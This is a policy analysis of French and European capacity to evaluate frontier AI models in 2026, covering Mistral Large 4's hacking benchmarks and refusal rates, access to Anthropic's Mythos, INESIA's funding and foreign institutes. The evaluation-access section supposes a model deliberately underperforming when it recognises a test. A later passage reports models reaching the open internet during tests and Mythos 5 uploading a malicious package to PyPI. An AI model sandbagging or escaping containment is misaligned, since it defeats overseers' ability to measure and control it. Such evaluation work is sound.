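Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 52 billion at a time. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's advanced chips. If each chip rents for five dollars an hour, running the model costs 20 dollars an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford even though most bored teenagers could not.

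The preview's best independent result was in hacking. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 82% on CyberGym-E2E, which asks a model to find, reproduce and repair real memory bugs in open-source software. Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* reported these scores on the firm's three cyber tests:

| Model | Weights | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E | Cyber Index |
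|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Open | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | Open since 29 October | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

Mistral correctly described its 82% as the highest score of any model. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero because they declined the tasks, as Mistral acknowledged. The Cyber Index matches a plain average of the three tests, so the refusals greatly lower both models' index scores. On the other two tests, Astra averages 50%, Opus 42.5% and Large 4 just 33.5%. The index is useful for choosing a model for security work, but it's a poor measure of hacking ability.

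The table also suggests that releasing Large 4 gave hackers little they didn't have. They could already download MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which was stronger on two of the three tests and nearly equal on the third. The final version of Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, the same as MiMo. It scored 51 on the Cyber Index, according to Mistral, behind MiMo and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Mistral conceded that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly, news.at reported. According to Mistral, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests from three public benchmarks. This is the highest rate of any open model in the company's own comparison, which lists Kimi K3 at 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 51%. That is an improvement for companies that use the model without modifying it. The rate doesn't apply to copies from which someone has removed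 the refusals, and Mistral's own version with reduced moderation shows that its engineers can weaken them.

Mistral's documents don't state whether Large 4 is a model with systemic risk under the AI Act, according to news.at. One can make a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months. To reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 60 days, each chip would have to perform

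10^25 / (3,800 × 60 × 86,400) ≈ 5 × 10^14

operations per second. That is about a fifth of the chip's rated speed for ordinary training calculations. Developers often manage 30% or more, so Large 4 probably crossed the threshold. The Act's exemptions for open models would then not apply. They might not apply anyway, because the licence requires anyone who offers the model as a service to others to buy a separate one from Mistral.

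If the estimate is right, Mistral has the full duties of a developer whose model poses a systemic risk. Mistral told AFP in the summer that it complies with the Act. It may have given the AI Office a full safety report on Large 4 that the public hasn't seen.

### Who tested it first

Mistral hasn't named the state authorities that tested the preview. ANSSI or another member of INESIA could have been among them, but there is no public sign of it. The testing partners that Mistral quotes talk mostly about how useful the model is. Booz Allen, an American government contractor, praised its cost and its ability to find vulnerabilities in source code. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, is getting a specialised version.

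ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the public body known to be testing Mistral's models. A spokesperson said in October that the agency is studying how well they find, repair and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral*. It wants to understand how AI could launch attacks and stop them. ENISA also tests closed models, and received access to Anthropic's Mythos in September. It hasn't said whether it tested Large 4 before Mistral released the weights, and it has no power under the AI Act to stop a release.

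Even the authorities that tested the preview examined a somewhat different model from the one people can download. Mistral continued training during the three weeks between the preview and the release, and the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, rose from 28% to 41%. The hacking scores hardly changed, but nobody could have known that without repeating the tests.

A French evaluator would need the final weights, with refusals turned off, for a fixed period before publication, perhaps two weeks. Mistral already gives selected partners a less restricted version, so providing one to an evaluator would take little extra work. The delay would cost Mistral some sales, which the DGE might not welcome.

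## Access to frontier models, money and staff in 2026

French evaluators can download Mistral's models and test them whenever they like. To test the most capable American models, they need the developer's permission, and in 2026 it became clear that they might also need the US government's permission.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations with access to its new model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Guillaume Princen, who handles the company's relations with startups from Paris, told AFP that the model was beginning to surpass humans at hacking (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic says it will put AI risks ‘on the table’ with Mythos*, 2026). Eleven American companies joined at the start, and the partners were to have exclusive access for at least three months to repair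 their own systems (Campus Cyber, 2026). The group soon had about 40 members, nearly all American.

The UK's AI Security Institute also had access to Mythos and published its results on 13 April. It found that the model could break into systems with weak security, and took this as a reminder to get basic security right. Campus Cyber drew on the same tests in concluding that the improvement was probably real, but wanted independent European experts to check.

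A European Commission spokesman said in late April that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had briefed the Bank of England but not the European Central Bank. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get the model. Anthropic agreed in principle around 1 June, but the two sides had yet to settle the terms, including how much of European systems the company would see. Anthropic had also insisted on US government approval before giving any foreign government access, according to Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données*.

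On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version that the company had just released to the public. *Coup de tonnerre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that the government cited national security after someone discovered a possible jailbreak. The order was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic took the models offline for everyone while publicly disputing the order. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic gradually restored access for some partners, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe obtient enfin l'accès à Mythos, le puissant modèle IA d'Anthropic*.

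The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, Boursorama reported. That was five months after the British institute published its results. Anthropic had released a better version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not get it. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more quickly, about a week after its launch on 3 September, according to Clubic.

There is no public evidence that ANSSI, INESIA or any other French body obtained Mythos, or more than ordinary access to Astra. The SGDSN could have a confidential arrangement, and ENISA may share its findings with ANSSI. But in April, French officials had to rely on what the British had written to learn what Mythos could do. In June, Orange and the bank Crédit Agricole were asking Anthropic for Mythos, but no company from France or the rest of the EU had yet joined Glasswing, according to Clubic's *Claude Mythos*.

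### Reactions in France

The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an independent council that advises the government, responded within weeks in *IA et cybersécurité* (2026). The council suspected that the talk of danger was partly marketing, since calling a model dangerous is an effective way to advertise it. It noted that in 2019 OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it six months later. It also thought that France knew far less about advanced models than Britain, the United States and China did. It proposed speeding up the creation of a European network of public and private evaluators around INESIA.

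These two positions are compatible, because the state needs its own tests whether or not developers exaggerate. It needs them to measure any exaggeration, and needs them even more if there is none.

The council was harsher after the June order. Its *Dependance Day ?* (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, 2026) called the cut-off a "kill switch" and urged France and Europe to build their own capacity for frontier research. It also criticised the revival of what it called the doctrine of catastrophic risk, which in its view lets a few companies justify their control of the technology with claims far from scientific consensus. These companies do profit from keeping rivals out, but that doesn't show that the danger is small. The council itself had called for evaluation two months earlier because France could not judge such claims on its own.

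ANSSI had published no official position on Mythos by 29 May, according to ActuIA. In his opening statement to the National Assembly's defence committee on 13 May, ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, said that AI was speeding up existing trends without causing a complete break, and that France could expect significantly more attacks in the coming years (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). He also warned that if everyone deploys the same few models, a flaw in one of them could affect a large part of the economy at once. He didn't mention Mythos or access to models.

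The Senate's delegation for business published its report on AI, *L'entreprise 5.0* (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), three weeks after the Mythos announcement. Michallet and Garnier described AI as above all a matter of competitiveness. They also wanted the state to treat it as part of national security by measuring how far companies depend on foreign technology, protecting their data and treating some AI contracts as defence contracts. The main proposals in their summary don't include testing models.

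On 30 April, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a national authority for digital technology and AI, which would report to him and impose security rules on all ministries. On 16 June, four days after the American order, he confirmed another 655 million euros for AI and promised to extend its use throughout public services, according to Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026).

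The same month, the deputy Patricia Lemoine asked the economy minister, in *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, whether France had a position in the talks between Anthropic and the Commission, and what France would refuse to let Mythos examine. She saw benefits for citizens if Mythos found flaws before criminals did, but worried about giving a list of the country's weaknesses to a company under American law. The National Assembly published her question without a reply.

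### Three levels of access

What an evaluator can learn depends on how much access to the system the developer provides. Suppose INESIA wants to test a closed model's hacking ability on 100 tasks that nobody outside the institute has seen.

Through the public interface, INESIA can send prompts to the model and read its answers. The model solves eight tasks, fails seven and refuses 85, so INESIA has learned very little about its abilities, though a good deal about its refusals. GPT-6 Astra's 0% on CyberGym-E2E was just as uninformative about that model's abilities, because it declined the tasks.

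Testing a version without safeguards gives a much better estimate of what a criminal could do after getting round the refusals or stealing the model. In this version, the same model solves 60 of the 100 tasks. Comparing the two results also shows that the safeguards stopped 52 of the 60 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or 87%, though this figure applies only to attackers who try no harder than the tester did.

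Mythos and Fable roughly match these first two levels, since Clubic describes Fable 5 as a restrained version of Mythos. A French agency could use Fable 5 like anyone else, except during the June suspension. ENISA probably has something close to the second level, but the Commission didn't specify in its announcement which safeguards remained.

At the third level, the evaluator gets the weights, or at least the right to retrain the model and examine its internal workings. INESIA could train the model briefly on a few dozen similar tasks and then repeat the test. If the model now solved 80 tasks, it probably already had abilities that it had not used before, because such short training seldom teaches that much. The original instructions may have been poor, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. An evaluator who can only send prompts has great difficulty telling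 whether a model lacks an ability or is not using it.

The developer's internal records also matter. According to Clubic, Anthropic disclosed in September that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. ENISA could have sent Mythos thousands of prompts without learning of this, because the evidence was in the company's logs.

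Evaluators can measure the wrong answers of the benefits office's chatbot through the public interface, without further access, because claimants will use the same interface. But that interface is almost useless for answering questions about deception or the most dangerous abilities.

### Credibility and permission

Bruno Sportisse thinks French evaluators can earn better access through scientific credibility and their own test sets, Alliancy reported in November 2026. This makes sense from a developer's point of view. Anthropic can already run every public test itself, so an outsider with only public tests has nothing to offer. A private set of attacks on French industrial software, written by people who know that software, might reveal a weakness that the company's staff would miss.

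Evaluators need good models to develop good tests, because a test set that looks hard on last year's model may be trivial for this year's, and they can only find out by running it. France has a workaround that most countries lack, because INESIA's members could develop their tests on open models from Mistral and others, then offer the tests to developers of closed models.

Credibility alone would not have secured access in June. Anthropic wanted American approval before it dealt with foreign governments, and then the American government withdrew the model from foreigners altogether. A foreign evaluator who had begun a six-month study in May would have lost the model partway through, however good the tests were. The British institute's close ties with American developers and the American government probably helped it as much as its science did.

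The Commission's power to examine models that pose a systemic risk offers another route to access. After months of talks, ENISA received Mythos within six weeks of that power taking effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission hasn't said whether the power was the reason. INESIA could benefit from the power only by working for the AI Office.

### Money for evaluation

The 13.5 million euros for Inria's evaluation programme amount to about 1.3% of the national AI strategy's budget for 2023 to 2025 and about 2% of the 655 million that Lecornu confirmed in June.

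These percentages give only a rough idea of priorities. The first budget covered three years of spending on everything from doctoral training to microchips. The second is an addition to France 2030, which also pays for Inria's programme, so that addition may include the 13.5 million. Neither percentage includes the permanent staff of INESIA's members, whose salaries come from ordinary budgets. If 20 permanent researchers and engineers spent half their time on evaluation, their work could be worth about a million euros a year.

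Cour des comptes auditors found that the 2023–2025 phase also set aside 36 million euros for INESIA's work on the evaluation and security of models. That is 3.4% of the phase's budget and more than twice what Anne Bouverot's commission had proposed for evaluation in 2024.

By 30 June 2025, five months after the institute's creation, the state had committed none of the 36 million euros and had not yet chosen an operator, the agency that handles the money in a France 2030 scheme. It had fully committed the six other budget lines in the same part of the strategy, on embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, including 65.6 million euros for embedded AI and 50 million for microelectronics.

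This delay is not unusual. The programme for university AI clusters, worth ten times as much, took three years from announcement to first commitments. Investments above 15 million euros need the approval of France 2030's executive committee and then of the Prime Minister, which takes several months. Inria's programme, at 13.5 million, is just below that threshold. It is unclear whether the money comes out of INESIA's 36 million. If it does, INESIA had 22.5 million left for everything else.

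A researcher or engineer costs a French public employer perhaps 90,000 euros a year. At that rate, 13.5 million euros would pay for 30 people for five years, with nothing left for computing. A team that size could do excellent work on a few subjects, but not cover hacking, biological weapons, deception, recruitment software and medical devices at the same time.

Computing need not be the largest expense. A test of 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, would use at most five billion tokens under the International Network's 2025 limit of 2.5 million per attempt. At ten euros per million tokens, that would cost up to 50,000 euros. Testing open models on public machines is cheaper but involves a longer wait. According to the Cour des comptes, researchers request more than five times the hours available on Jean Zay, the main public supercomputer for AI, partly because they now use it to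 evaluate large language models. Retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities would add to that demand.

Experienced staff are probably the scarcest resource. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that ANSSI's largest operation against a single intrusion took 2,500 days of work, or 20 people for six months. A thorough study of one frontier model could easily need a team of that size, which ANSSI would have to take away from defending hospitals and ministries. The Conseil de l’IA et du numérique noted that, apart from Mistral and a few others, France offers very few jobs building or evaluating models at the frontier of AI. People who want such work tend to leave, which leaves France with fewer candidates when money does arrive.

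### The audit of the strategy

The Cour des comptes was fairly positive about trustworthy AI, finding real progress and placing France at the forefront of several European initiatives. French teams had won funding in all five EU calls for AI testing facilities, and France was coordinating the only project to prepare European support centres for tests under the AI Act. Inria had also led the development of the ranking of language models in French.

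Most of these achievements are testing capacities, and the auditors cited no results from using them apart from the ranking. They also counted trust among the aims of industrial policy, because it makes models more competitive and helps them spread. They mentioned cyberattacks and new weapons made with the help of AI in only one paragraph, on defence and security.

The auditors were more critical of how the state ran the strategy, including its slow spending. The national coordinator for AI worked within the DGE with essentially one deputy, and decisions passed through several committees. The auditors wanted to replace the coordinator with a general secretariat under the Prime Minister, with its own staff and authority over the budget. They also wanted the council that later wrote about Mythos to have a group of evaluators from regulators, certification bodies and test centres.

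Such a secretariat would have the authority to settle disagreements between the SGDSN and the DGE about publishing a test, without referring them to the Prime Minister. It could also arrange a single agreement with a developer for all four members of INESIA. But it would also be responsible for promoting AI, so its decisions might not favour the evaluators.

The auditors also found that the government had launched the third phase without thoroughly evaluating the first two or making a detailed comparison with other countries' policies.

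### The British, Canadian and German institutes

By its own account, the British institute had an annual budget of 66 million pounds (about 75 million euros) in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. That one-year budget was more than five times the funding for Inria's entire programme and about twice INESIA's unspent allocation. The British institute has published tests of named models since 2024.

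Like INESIA and ANSSI, the UK AI Security Institute has no legal personality. It is part of the British science ministry, but it has a director, a team and a budget, and the ministry can sign an agreement with a developer on its behalf. The French government could give INESIA a head and 50 posts inside the SGDSN without a new law.

France's funding compares better with Canada's. The Canadian government announced its institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars (about 31 million euros) over five years, slightly less than INESIA's 36 million. The institute belongs to the federal innovation department and works largely through CIFAR, a research organisation that awards grants to scientists, and the National Research Council, which carries out projects on the government's priorities. This is closer to the French model of relying on existing institutions. The main difference is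 that outside researchers can apply for Canadian money, while INESIA has no known grant scheme.

The German AI Safety and Security Institute is too new to compare fairly with INESIA on money, staff or results. As late as November 2025, the Cour des comptes described France as the only EU country setting up an AI safety institute. That early start gives France some advantage, but Germany could quickly overtake INESIA if it gave its own institute a permanent team.

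### Is a national evaluator needed?

One could conclude from these figures that France is right not to copy Britain. The AI Act gives power over frontier models to the Commission, and ENISA already has access to Mythos 5 and Astra. If 27 governments each tested the same model, they would compete for the same few specialists, and a developer might reasonably refuse to deal with all of them. The Cour des comptes argued more generally that Europe should handle the parts of AI policy that require critical mass, and testing the most advanced models seems to be one of them. France could then concentrate on contributing expertise, as LNE is doing in the consortium on cyber risks.

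This is a strong argument for dividing the work, but a weaker one for leaving it to Brussels. The AI Office has few safety staff and relies on outsiders for most kinds of tests. Governments are also reluctant to share what they know about attacks on their own armies and power plants, so some tests will have to stay national. ENISA's five-month wait suggests that negotiating for a whole continent isn't necessarily faster. France could specialise in two or three subjects, such as hacking and tests in French, and rely on its partners for the rest, but it would still need a permanent team.

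Others think France should fund developers first. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique called Europe's dependence on American and Chinese models a serious vulnerability, and the June order is a good example. In their view, a country is not safe if its hospitals can lose their best defensive tool overnight, however well it tests models. They also argue that a domestic industry trains the engineers evaluators need and provides models that no foreign government can withdraw, so the hundreds of millions spent on competitiveness partly pay for safety too.

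This is largely true, particularly for cybersecurity. But a strong national developer also gives the government a reason not to examine it too closely, and Mistral has yet to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Testing French models also doesn't reveal what American ones can do. Britain's institute tested Mythos months before anyone in the EU, even though Britain has no domestically owned developer at the level of Anthropic or OpenAI (though Google DeepMind is based in London). The two kinds of spending hardly compete, since 2% of the money announced in June would double Inria's evaluation programme.
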